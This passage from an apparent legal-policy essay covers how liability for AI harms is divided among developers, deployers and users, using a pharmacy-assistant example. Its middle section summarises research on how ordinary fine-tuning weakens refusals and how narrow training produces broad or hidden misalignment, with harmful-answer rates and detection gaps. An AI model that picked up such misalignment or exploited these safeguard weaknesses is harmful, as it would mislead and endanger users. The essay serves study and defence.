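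The bill would protect developers only from liability for the largest harms. Suppose a developer carelessly misses a dangerous weakness, and each victim of the resulting chemical attack loses $1 million. The developer could owe $99 million if 99 people were seriously injured, but would owe nothing if 100 were and it had met the bill's conditions. A cap on damages would still leave victims with some compensation while addressing one argument for the protection, which is that no company could pay for the worst disasters.

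The bill doesn't require anyone else to pay. Victims could sue the attackers, who are unlikely to have the money, or a careless deployer. If the deployer had taken reasonable care, or if the attackers had used the developer's own chatbot, the victims might have nobody worth suing. The bill also covers harmful acts that AI agents commit without meaningful human intervention. In these cases there may be no user who chose the harm, so the main reason for moving responsibility away from the developer no longer applies.

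The bill did not get out of committee. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times and then returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on 22 May. Illinois enacted SB 315 instead. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that this law requires large frontier developers to publish safety information and undergo annual outside audits, but gives injured people no new right to sue.

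Another Illinois bill, introduced the day after SB 3444, shows how a legislature can assign liability to a deployer so that an injured person at least knows whom to sue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) would make a deployer liable as if it were the developer when it makes a material and substantial change to the product, or when it causes the harm by intentionally misusing the product against the express warranty.

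### Senator Lummis's RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a federal shield for AI that professionals use. Under the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, a developer would be immune from civil liability for errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client. The professional must be exercising independent judgment. To qualify, the developer must:

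1. publish a "model card", which describes the training data, test results, known limits and safeguards;
2. publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, leaving out only trade secrets unrelated to safety and justifying each omission in writing;
3. give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limits, the ways it fails and its appropriate uses.

The developer has 30 days to update these documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new type of failure. If it misses the deadline and the omission causes later harm, it loses its immunity for that harm. The immunity never covers reckless or wilful misconduct. In a statement from her office, Sen. Cynthia Lummis denied that the bill gives AI "blanket immunity" and said professionals would keep their duty to verify outputs and stand behind their advice.

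To receive protection under the RISE Act, developers would at least have to disclose much of what a careful professional needs, including test results, which the standard contracts do not promise.

The bill would probably cover the pharmacy accident, because the pharmacist is a licensed professional and the patient relied on the pharmacist's judgment. Its definition of a developer includes companies that modify a product or sell it under their own name, so both the laboratory and the software firm could claim immunity. If the patient typed the question into a website instead, the immunity would not apply, because no professional would be using the product.

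If both companies are immune in the earlier $2 million example, the patient can sue only the chain and its pharmacist. Under joint and several liability, the chain could have to pay the full $2 million and probably could not recover any of it from the two companies. Under proportionate liability, if the court still counted the immune companies' shares, the patient would receive only the chain's 20 per cent, or $400,000. The RISE Act leaves either the chain or the patient to bear the cost of the developers' carelessness.

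The bill has made no progress. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill was introduced on 12 June 2025. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

### Older doctrines that protect suppliers

American courts already excuse suppliers in some cases where another party is better placed to prevent an injury. The rules vary by state, and each has conditions that an AI developer would have to meet.

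**Component parts.** A company that makes a part is generally not liable just because someone else built a dangerous product with it. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, has two exceptions. The company is liable if the part was itself defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. The tank maker in *Zaza* escaped liability under similar reasoning.

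The laboratory could rely on this rule if its model was sound and the software firm's fine-tuning removed the warnings, but not if the original model was already defective. The patient might also argue that the laboratory helped with the integration by running the fine-tuning on its computers, although the firm chose the training examples. Courts have not settled how much help would prevent an AI developer from relying on the rule.

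A supplier may also have to warn about dangers that appear only when someone adds another part. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered ship equipment that needed asbestos parts, which the Navy added later. It held that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires the added part, the manufacturer has reason to know the combination is dangerous, and it has no reason to believe users will realise this. The ruling applies to maritime law, and its first condition fits AI poorly because a model usually works without fine-tuning. But a laboratory that knows a certain kind of fine-tuning removes a model's warnings has a similar reason to tell its customers.

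Under the sophisticated user defense, a manufacturer need not warn trained people about a danger they should know about from their training. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician said a refrigerant had injured his lungs by giving off a toxic gas when he heated it. The California Supreme Court rejected his claim because technicians with his training knew or should have known about this danger.

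A pharmacist should know that some antibiotics strengthen warfarin's effect, so this rule might defeat a claim that the laboratory failed to warn about that interaction. It would help the laboratory less against a claim that the model tended to give false reassurance, because pharmacists are not trained in how fine-tuning changes a model. The rule also concerns missing warnings and does not excuse every other kind of defect.

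In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the same court set stricter conditions for suppliers that leave a knowledgeable buyer to warn everyone else. The supplier must show that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to pass on the warning. Courts consider how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could practically have warned people directly. A developer would therefore need more than a clause in its terms telling customers to warn their users. If it knew that many customers ignored the clause, its reliance on them would be hard to defend.

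Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug can usually warn the doctor instead of the patient. The doctor knows the patient's medical history and decides whether the drug's benefits justify its risks. The warning must be adequate, and the doctor must be in a position to use it.

A federal appeals court explained the limits of this rule in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a case about a man who became paralysed after a mass polio vaccination. Nobody had weighed the risks for him individually, so the manufacturer had to make sure recipients received a warning. New Jersey's Supreme Court later held that a drug company could not rely only on doctors if it advertised directly to patients.

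The RISE Act resembles this doctrine but protects developers more broadly. A drug maker that warns doctors properly can still be liable if it makes a contaminated batch. Under the RISE Act, a developer that published its documents would be immune even from claims that it trained or tested the model carelessly. The comparison with doctors is also weaker if the pharmacy chain tells its staff to rely on the assistant, because they may then stop judging each answer themselves.

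**Optional safety equipment.** *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999) concerned a school bus driver whom a colleague had struck while reversing another bus in the company's yard. The manufacturer sold an alarm that sounded when a bus reversed, but the bus company had declined it because the noise would disturb the neighbours. New York's highest court held that leaving safety equipment optional does not make a product defective if three conditions hold:

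1. The buyer thoroughly understands the product and its use, and knows that the safety feature is available.
2. The product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature in some normal circumstances of use.
3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without the feature for its own intended use.

The bus company met these conditions, which also help to explain why the court in *Bexiga* reached the opposite result. A reversing alarm is useful in some yards and a nuisance in others, but the punch press operator in that case needed protection from the ram in any factory. In 2019 New York's highest court refused to exclude rented machines from the *Scarangella* rule, so the rule can apply even when the party that turned down a safety feature is not the person who later uses the product.

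Suppose the laboratory offered an optional filter that checked answers about medicines against a drug database. A games company could sensibly refuse it, but the pharmacy software firm would have far less reason to. If it did refuse, the laboratory could argue that a firm selling to pharmacies understood the choice. But the firm could not properly weigh the risk of leaving the filter off if the laboratory had not told it that fine-tuning had weakened the model's warnings.

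### How nuclear law protects reactor suppliers

Nuclear law has a complete system for moving liability away from suppliers. A nuclear accident could bankrupt the company that built the reactor or supplied a valve, so many suppliers refused to enter the market without protection. Lawmakers responded with "channelling", which directs claims for nuclear damage to the company operating the plant.

Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, victims generally claim only against the operator. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless. The operator must hold insurance or other financial security. It can recover its losses from a supplier only if their contract expressly allows this, but it can also claim against an individual who deliberately caused the damage.

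In countries that follow the revised Paris Convention, in force since 2022, operators are liable for at least €700 million. For countries that have also joined a supplementary convention, public money raises the total available to €1.5 billion.

In the United States, by contrast, the *Price-Anderson Act* of 1957 leaves suppliers liable, but the financial cover that operators must maintain also pays claims against suppliers. Since 2024 each large plant has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, operators across the industry contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor they own. Together these layers provide roughly $16 billion, which is also the limit on total liability. Congress has promised to consider further help for victims beyond that amount.

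India's 2010 nuclear liability law gave suppliers less protection. It let operators recover compensation from suppliers whose defective equipment caused an accident. American and French companies had planned to build reactors there, but none of those projects went ahead, and parliament removed the rule in December 2025. This supports the claim that liability can make suppliers withhold a product, although disputes over price also delayed the projects.

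SB 3444 copied the protection that nuclear law gives suppliers, but not the rules that make a named party pay without proof of fault, require insurance and provide public money. The RISE Act leaves professionals with their existing duties, but it does not make them pay for errors they could not reasonably have caught. A law that properly channelled AI claims to deployers would have to make them strictly liable and ensure that they could pay.

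Such a law would also be harder to administer for AI. The United States has fewer than 100 working power reactors, and regulators license every operator and inspect every plant. AI deployers are far more numerous, and many need no licence to start a business. Open-weight models can reach deployers that no regulator or developer has heard of.

### When do deployers fit these assumptions?

The older doctrines mostly assume that the party after the supplier understands the danger and can do something about it. They do not always require that party to be able to pay, but a victim may recover nothing without this. AI deployers and users differ widely on all three points:

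| Party | Understands the danger? | Can reduce it? | Can pay a $2 million claim? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large hospital group with its own testing team | Yes, if the developer shares its test results | Yes | Usually |
| Software firm with a dozen employees | Only what its own tests reveal | Partly | Only with good insurance |
| Pharmacist using the assistant | Knows the medicines but not the model | Yes, if there is time to check | Usually through the employer |
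| Person using a chatbot at home | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom |
| Criminal using a model | Yes | Yes, but does not want to | Seldom |

The hospital group is the best candidate to take over duties from a developer. It can test the product on its own cases, insure itself, and refuse to buy the product. But it still needs information that only the developer has. A hospital told only that "outputs may be wrong" is not the informed buyer that *Scarangella* requires.

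Professionals can also get worse at catching errors as they use the assistant, because people who supervise reliable machines tend to check them less carefully over time. Suppose one in every 500 of the assistant's answers is dangerous and a pharmacist asks it 25 questions a day. The pharmacist would see a dangerous answer about once every 20 working days, after hundreds of good ones. The pharmacist may still be at fault for missing the error, but the developer should not design its product to depend on perfect human checking.

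The table also shows a difficulty with the strongest moral argument for this view. Criminals deserve more blame than anyone else in the chain, but they are among the least likely to compensate their victims. Holding only them responsible would be fair to a developer that had taken reasonable precautions, but if the developer had carelessly left out a cheap safeguard, it would leave the victim to bear losses that the developer's mistake helped cause.

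Lawmakers could write these assumptions into the law by protecting a developer only for uses where the deployer had seen the relevant test results, employed people able to act on them and carried enough insurance. The laboratory could then rely on the hospital group to check the model's medical answers, but it could rely on the pharmacy software firm only after the firm had $2 million of insurance and knew how fine-tuning might affect the model's warnings.

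## Who can prevent harm after a model is fine-tuned or built into a product

People who want to hold developers, deployers or users responsible usually assume that their chosen party understands the danger and can do something about it. Whether that is true depends on how the customer gets the model and how fine-tuning changes it. Researchers have measured the effects of fine-tuning many times since 2023, and their results do not fully support any of the three views.

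### Four ways to supply a model

The software firm in the pharmacy example uploaded its training examples, and the laboratory fine-tuned the model on its own servers. The firm could instead have used plain API access, writing instructions for the model and connecting it to documents without changing the model itself. It could have bought fine-tuning or API access from a cloud company that hosts the laboratory's model, or downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own machines.

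| Arrangement | Developer | Customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain API access | Can read prompts and answers unless privacy terms prevent it. Can change the model, add filters or cut off a customer | Controls its own instructions, documents and product design. Cannot change the model |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Can also inspect the training examples, control the training and test the result before switching it on | Chooses the examples and a few settings. Can test the answers but does not receive the model's parameters |
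| Hosting by a cloud company | Can repair the model, but may not see prompts, answers or training examples | Has much the same control as with the developer's own API, but deals with the host |
| Open weights | Controls the model only until release | Can inspect, change and test the parameters, but usually cannot see the original training data |

A developer that fine-tunes models for its customers has the most opportunities to check them. It can add its own safety examples to the customer's data, test the new version and refuse to switch it on. The customer can also test the model's answers, but if it finds a problem, it can only try again with different data or ask the developer for help.

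When a cloud company hosts a developer's model, signs of a problem may appear in logs that only the host can read, but only the developer can repair the model. The contract between the two companies determines whether the developer learns of the problem.

### Harmless data can weaken safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, October 2023) reported that customers could weaken this training by accident. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on three public datasets of ordinary material. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers. LLaVA-Instruct, which they used only with Llama-2, contains questions about images.

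They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited. Another model, GPT-4, scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that received a 5:

| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
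| Llama-2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

In the first row, the number of answers with the worst score rose from about 18 to about 105. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the categories with the most damage. More aggressive training settings generally increased the damage.

Mixing refusals of harmful requests into the fine-tuning data helped only partly. With 250 such examples added to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent. With 1,000 it was 22.1 per cent, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

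Both models are now obsolete, but the problem has persisted in newer ones. *SafeGene* (2026) evaluates a reusable safety add-on for fine-tuned models across five model families and four ordinary tasks. In its tests, prompts designed to obtain harmful answers succeeded 32.2 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 39.9 per cent afterwards. The add-on reduced the rate to 28.4 per cent without making the models worse at their tasks.

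Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical version broke safety rules less often in seven pairs, and there was no significant difference overall. Even within Google's MedGemma family, the smaller model did worse than its counterpart and the larger one did better. Some of the medical models may have had extra safety training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of medical data. But it suggests that the software firm could not have predicted from the subject of its data whether its assistant would become more or less safe.

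Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think that most well-intentioned companies are unaware that their fine-tuned models have become less safe. They also found that safety scores varied surprisingly after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. A single passing score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

### When narrow training changes a model broadly

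The models in these experiments became more willing to obey harmful requests. In February 2025, another group of researchers described "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour began to behave badly in unrelated conversations, even when nobody asked it for anything harmful.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Nature, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with none before fine-tuning. When one user mentioned being bored, for example, it suggested taking expired medicines. The newer GPT-4.1 gave such harmful or hostile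 answers about 50 per cent of the time.

In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than the code itself. Other researchers have produced similar results by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips.

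A pharmacy firm is unlikely to train a model on deliberately bad advice, but it might include old conversations in which pharmacists gave wrong or outdated advice. Nobody has shown that ordinary human mistakes would have the same effect, because most experiments used data at least partly written by AI. In one experiment that used incorrect answers written by people, the model became misaligned but also tended to become incoherent.

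The effect is also less common than the first results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open-weight models, training each one twice on insecure code and comparing it with a version trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Three others did so once. The paper also notes that Betley's team originally found a rate of only 6 per cent on a larger set of questions chosen in advance. The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions selected because they produced interesting answers.

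Schreiber and Goldstein found that bad behaviour usually appeared late in training. In five of seven training runs that produced a misaligned model, the last saved version that was still safe had learned at least 90 per cent of the task. Betley and colleagues had earlier studied one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and concluded that stopping training early would probably not solve the problem. The two teams used different models and measures, so stopping early is a promising precaution but not a dependable one.

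A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model can save and test as many intermediate versions as it likes, but some customers of closed models cannot. Schreiber and Goldstein could not get intermediate versions of GPT-4o from OpenAI, so they made the model learn more slowly, which removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance. If a provider does not share the intermediate versions, only the provider can see when the model starts to change.

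### Filtering the data and testing the result

A developer that fine-tunes models for customers could first screen the customers' training data. This would catch openly harmful examples but not harmless ones that weaken a model's safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely reduced safety, and notes that such examples can pass through harmful-content filters.

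Filters can also miss bad behaviour that leaves no visible trace in the data. In an experiment published in Nature in April 2026, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned and had it write sequences of numbers. They then deleted any sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. A firm that fine-tunes on another AI model's answers therefore cannot ensure they are safe just by reading them.

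The developer may be better able to estimate the risk in advance. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that safeguards last longer when the developer's safety-training data is less similar to the customer's data. Normally only the developer holds both sets of data and can compare them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that signals inside a model before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. An API customer cannot see these signals, but a company with an open-weight model can.

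Developers can also add safety examples during training. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) recommends this for companies that offer fine-tuning through an API, and describes the overhead as low. The overhead depends on the number of examples. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that if safety examples make up a third of the final data, the training set grows by half. Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds no examples but attaches an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the existing training data, so that the model is less likely to behave that way without the instruction.

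Whichever precaution the developer takes, somebody still has to test the finished model. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that tests a fine-tuned model on seven sets of questions and compares its refusals with the original model's. It also includes a set of harmless questions that sound alarming, because a model that refused everything would be useless but score perfectly on the other tests. Seth and colleagues think whoever fine-tuned the model is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage, because the problem is in the new version, not the one the developer released.

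That is a good argument when the fine-tuner holds the model. When the laboratory runs the fine-tuning on its own servers, "whoever did the fine-tuning" could mean either company, because the firm chose the data but the laboratory did the training and holds the new version. Some of the repairs that Seth and colleagues describe work directly on the model's parameters, which the firm never receives.

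The choice of test questions matters as much as the choice of tester. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. On the standard questions both models looked almost perfectly safe. The researchers then told the models to format their answers like computer code, which made the test resemble the insecure part of the training data:

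| Model trained on 20% insecure code | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |

After further training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, the models did well on the standard questions but could still misbehave when a prompt contained hints of programming. Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments were small and artificial, but they show that a model can pass a general safety test and still fail in the setting it was trained for.

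An average score can hide problems too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a study of open-weight models, found that models with similar overall scores could behave badly in very different ways, and that a low overall rate sometimes hid a large change in one kind of behaviour. Results can also depend on details that nobody intended to test. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but largely because the answers differed in length. Once the researchers removed those differences, the models could become misaligned again.

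### Foresight, detection and cost

The software firm probably could not have foreseen that fine-tuning on its particular data would remove safety warnings. Its examples looked harmless, and it had no access to the laboratory's safety training. It could have learned that fine-tuning is risky in general, because researchers have published on the subject since 2023. But a court might hesitate to expect a dozen people who make pharmacy software to follow machine-learning research.

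The developer has a weaker excuse, since it sells fine-tuning and employs people who follow this research. From late 2023 it should have known that harmless data can weaken refusals. Emergent misalignment was harder to anticipate, and the first results surprised even researchers in the field, according to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. A developer could reasonably have missed that danger in 2024, but not in late 2026. The date matters for legal tests that depend on whether a developer could have foreseen a modification or its effects.

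A laboratory that knows fine-tuning can remove safety behaviour can also warn its customers. Adding a short warning and a recommended set of test questions to the page where customers upload their data would take almost no effort. A firm that ignored the warning would find it harder to blame the laboratory.

The laboratory could have detected some kinds of change but not others. Most of these experiments measured whether models would obey harmful requests or make hostile remarks, and none measured whether a model had stopped mentioning that an antibiotic strengthens warfarin. The assistant might pass every general safety test and still give the pharmacist false reassurance. To find that fault, someone would have to ask about drug interactions and know the right answers, and the firm knew it was building a product for pharmacists.

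Suppose an automated test asks a fine-tuned model 1,000 general safety questions, and producing and grading each answer costs 2 cents. The laboratory would pay $20 per model, or $200,000 for 10,000 customers' models. If a pharmacist earning $80 an hour also spent three minutes checking each of 300 answers about medicines, that would take 15 hours and cost $1,200. A firm could easily afford this for its own product, but the laboratory would need $12 million and experts in each customer's field to arrange a similar check for every customer.

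Rare errors need longer tests. If one answer in 500 is dangerous, the probability that a test of *n* independent questions finds no dangerous answers is:

(1 − 1/500)^*n*

With 300 questions, the pharmacist's check would have about a 55 per cent chance of missing the problem. That chance falls to about 13.5 per cent with 1,000 questions and about 0.25 per cent with 3,000. At the same speed, checking 3,000 answers would take a pharmacist 150 hours and cost $12,000, though a standard database of drug interactions could do much of that work automatically. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble those that pharmacists really ask, and Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that this resemblance is important.

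These costs support an automated general test by the developer and a specialist test by the deployer. The argument for the developer's test is strongest when the developer does the fine-tuning on its own servers, because it already has the new version and the training examples, and could write some test questions to resemble those examples. Qi and colleagues similarly think that companies offering fine-tuning through an API should use their control over training and check the results, but that a business fine-tuning a model for schoolchildren should invest as much in safety as the original developer did. They also warn that fine-tuning might break the legal link between the developer and the harm if the original model could not have caused it. The developer could then be best placed to run a cheap test but have little legal reason to do so.

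### A study of 1,901 AI incidents

Experiments show what can go wrong with a model, but not how often each company in the chain is involved when real products cause harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study to record these roles, though it mainly examines whether companies tell investors about the risks of their AI. It covers 9,001 incidents from three public databases, dating from January 2016 to September 2026. Of these, 1,901 involved a company that had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) both before and after the incident.

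The researchers identified each system's provider and deployer using the European AI Act's definitions. In the pharmacy example, these would be the software firm and the pharmacy chain. The researchers also coded upstream suppliers, such as the laboratory, whose models are built into other companies' products.

They then checked whether any of the companies had mentioned the relevant type of risk in its filings:

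| Was the type of risk in the company's filings? | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither before nor after the incident | 950 | 50.0% |
| Both before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |

Companies that provided the AI system had disclosed the type of risk in their investor filings beforehand in 58 per cent of incidents. The figure was 38 per cent for companies that both provided and deployed the system, and 24 per cent for those that only deployed it. This is weak evidence that suppliers understand AI risks better than their customers do, because what companies told investors may differ from what they knew. A few companies also have a large effect on the results. Tesla, for example, had disclosed the relevant risk before 93 per cent of its incidents.

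The main analysis left out upstream suppliers. Including them added 53 incidents, mostly through Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA, and barely changed the results. The 53 are only the extra incidents that qualified because a supplier filed with the SEC, so they don't show that model developers contribute to few accidents. The count excluded privately held developers such as OpenAI, which the researchers linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

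The databases also depend on news coverage, which favours large companies and English-speaking countries. A reporter may learn that a pharmacy's AI assistant gave bad advice without finding out which model it used or whether anyone had fine-tuned it. Even the company using the system can be hard to identify. AI models labelled most of the incidents, and when two models labelled the same ones, their labels matched less often for deployers than for providers. Of the 3,828 incidents in the full collection that involved malicious use, 1,706 had no organisation listed as the AI's provider or deployer.

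The companies publish little to fill these gaps. They reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their own filings, so a developer that waits for public reports will hear about few of the failures in its customers' products.

### What developers and deployers can monitor

A developer with an API can look for failures directly, and it can see more of them than any single deployer. Suppose a flaw produces a dangerous answer to one in every 20,000 questions about medicines. A pharmacy chain whose staff ask 250 questions a day would see a dangerous answer about once every 80 working days and might dismiss it as a fluke. A developer with 400 such customers would process 100,000 questions a day, and about five would get dangerous answers. It could notice the pattern within a week and correct the model for everyone.

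But the developer would first have to recognise the dangerous answers. A reply that an antibiotic is safe looks the same whether or not the patient takes warfarin, and the patient's other medicines may appear only in the pharmacy's records. Although the developer has far more conversations to study, the pharmacy chain that deployed the model can find out whether the pharmacist caught the mistake and whether the patient was harmed.

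Privacy limits what the developer can look at. Medical confidentiality, data protection law and trade secrets give customers reasons to keep their prompts from outsiders, and some contracts restrict how long a developer may store them or who may read them. If customers with such contracts asked 60 per cent of the questions in the example, the developer could look for only two of the five dangerous answers each day. Qi and colleagues note that screening training data also raises concerns about privacy and intellectual property, because it means inspecting customers' files.

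These restrictions are often strictest where mistakes do the most damage, such as in hospitals and banks. A developer could use automated tools to flag suspicious answers and delete the rest, so that its staff read very few conversations. Some customers will refuse even this, but they could agree to monitor their own systems and report serious failures without sending patients' details. OpenAI's terms for US government agencies include part of this arrangement by requiring some agencies to moderate content themselves. A developer that has agreed not to monitor a system cannot fairly be blamed for missing problems that monitoring would have revealed, but it can still be blamed for ignoring a report.

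Reports are still needed when the software firm uses the model through an API without fine-tuning it. The firm could make the model less careful, for instance by telling it to keep every answer under 20 words. The laboratory might be able to read that instruction, but it would not see how pharmacists acted on the shorter answers.

### Open weights after release

Rules that assign safety duties based on control are hardest to apply to open-weight models. Before release, the developer has more control over the model than anyone else. After release, the developer cannot see who uses the model, correct downloaded copies or cut off a careless customer. It can publish a better version and a warning, but people can keep using the old version.

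Other people can also publish modified versions. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on repairing fine-tuned models, examines small open-weight models that people had fine-tuned and shared on Hugging Face. Some makers had adapted a model for programming or cybersecurity, while others had trained one on harmful data or removed its refusals. Some makers published no safety notes. A pharmacy software firm might build its assistant on a model that two makers had fine-tuned in turn, each assuming that someone earlier had tested it.

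Someone who modifies an open-weight model can stop training early, compare the model with the original and repair its parameters directly, which an API customer cannot do. Seth and colleagues describe a repair that takes seconds, although it needs copies of the model from before and after safety training. A hobbyist or a small firm may have all the necessary files but not know that the model needs repairing.

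The developer can still run useful tests before release, because it can easily predict how people will ordinarily fine-tune the model, even if the effects are harder to predict. It could fine-tune the model on typical medical, legal and customer-service data, measure how much safety behaviour remains and publish the results. Ten such trials would cost little compared with training a frontier model. If fine-tuning on harmless medical data regularly removed the model's warnings, the developer could improve its safety training, tell users which tests to run or decide not to release the model.

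Qi and colleagues suggest that an open-weight licence might require a fine-tuned model to pass the developer's safety tests before users publish it. They add that such terms can be difficult to monitor and enforce. A responsible firm would probably comply, but a developer cannot enforce a licence against people it does not know about.

Suppose the software firm downloads the laboratory's open-weight model, and the laboratory later discovers that fine-tuning on medical conversations makes it overconfident about drug interactions. The laboratory can only post a notice and hope the firm reads it, and the firm or the pharmacy chain would have to withdraw the assistant. If the firm had used the model through the laboratory's API instead, the laboratory could have suspended every affected model the same day.

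## Whether a deployer's or user's wrongdoing ends the developer's responsibility

Even a developer that could easily have tested or repaired its model may argue that somebody else's later mistake caused the injury. In the pharmacy example, the laboratory would blame the software firm for its fine-tuning, the chain for dropping its second check, and the pharmacist for handing over the tablets. Courts deal with such arguments under the law of causation.

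### When a later act breaks the link

An injured person has to prove two kinds of causation. Factual cause usually means that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Proximate cause limits liability further, because almost every injury has many factual causes. A car dealer is a factual cause of every accident its customers have, but no court would make the dealer pay for them all.

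An intervening act is something another person does between the defendant's carelessness and the injury. If it ends the defendant's liability, lawyers call it a superseding cause. American courts generally ask whether the later act was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an earlier edition of the summary of American law quoted above, applies this test even to crimes. A hotel that leaves its master keys on an unattended desk cannot escape liability by blaming the thief, because theft is the reason to lock up the keys.

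In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co* (1910), a derailed tank car leaked gasoline into a street in Louisville, and a man struck a match that set off an explosion. The Kentucky court held that the railway would remain liable if the man had been careless, for instance in lighting a cigar, but not if he had meant to start a fire. Courts today are less willing to excuse a defendant just because someone else's later act was deliberate.

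*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) concerned a Los Angeles radio station that offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the area. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road, killing the motorist. The Supreme Court of California upheld a verdict against the station because it could foresee that young listeners would drive recklessly to win, and its contest encouraged them to. Plaintiffs can make a similar argument about a chatbot whose design encourages the behaviour its terms prohibit.

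In *Pittsburg Reduction Co. v. Horton* (1908), a company that mined bauxite in Arkansas had left blasting caps where a ten-year-old boy found them. His parents let him keep them, and about a week later he traded one to a schoolmate, who lost a hand when it exploded. The court held that the company was not liable because the parents' decision had broken the causal link between its carelessness and the injury. A deployer that discovers a dangerous fault and keeps selling the product is in a similar position to the parents, but one that merely fails to find the fault is not, because someone else's failure to prevent harm does not normally excuse the party whose carelessness caused it.

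Suppose the laboratory in the pharmacy example was careless, either in training the original model or in failing to warn customers about fine-tuning. The table applies these principles to four things that might have happened next:

| Later act | Likely effect on the laboratory's liability |
| --- | --- |
| The pharmacist trusts the assistant's answer and does not check it | Continues, because misplaced trust is an obvious risk of a confident wrong answer |
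| The software firm's ordinary fine-tuning weakens the model's warnings | Probably continues, because researchers have described this effect since 2023 |
| The software firm finds the fault and keeps selling the assistant | May end, especially if the laboratory had warned the firm or offered a repair |
| A pharmacist uses the assistant to plan a poisoning | Probably ends, unless the laboratory carelessly left out a safeguard against such crimes |

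If a deployer's or user's wrongdoing does not break the causal link between the developer's conduct and the harm, it can still reduce the damages the developer pays. Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility. A developer sued over misuse will therefore usually argue first that the user's conduct ended its liability, and then that the user should bear most of the blame.

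### Raine v. OpenAI

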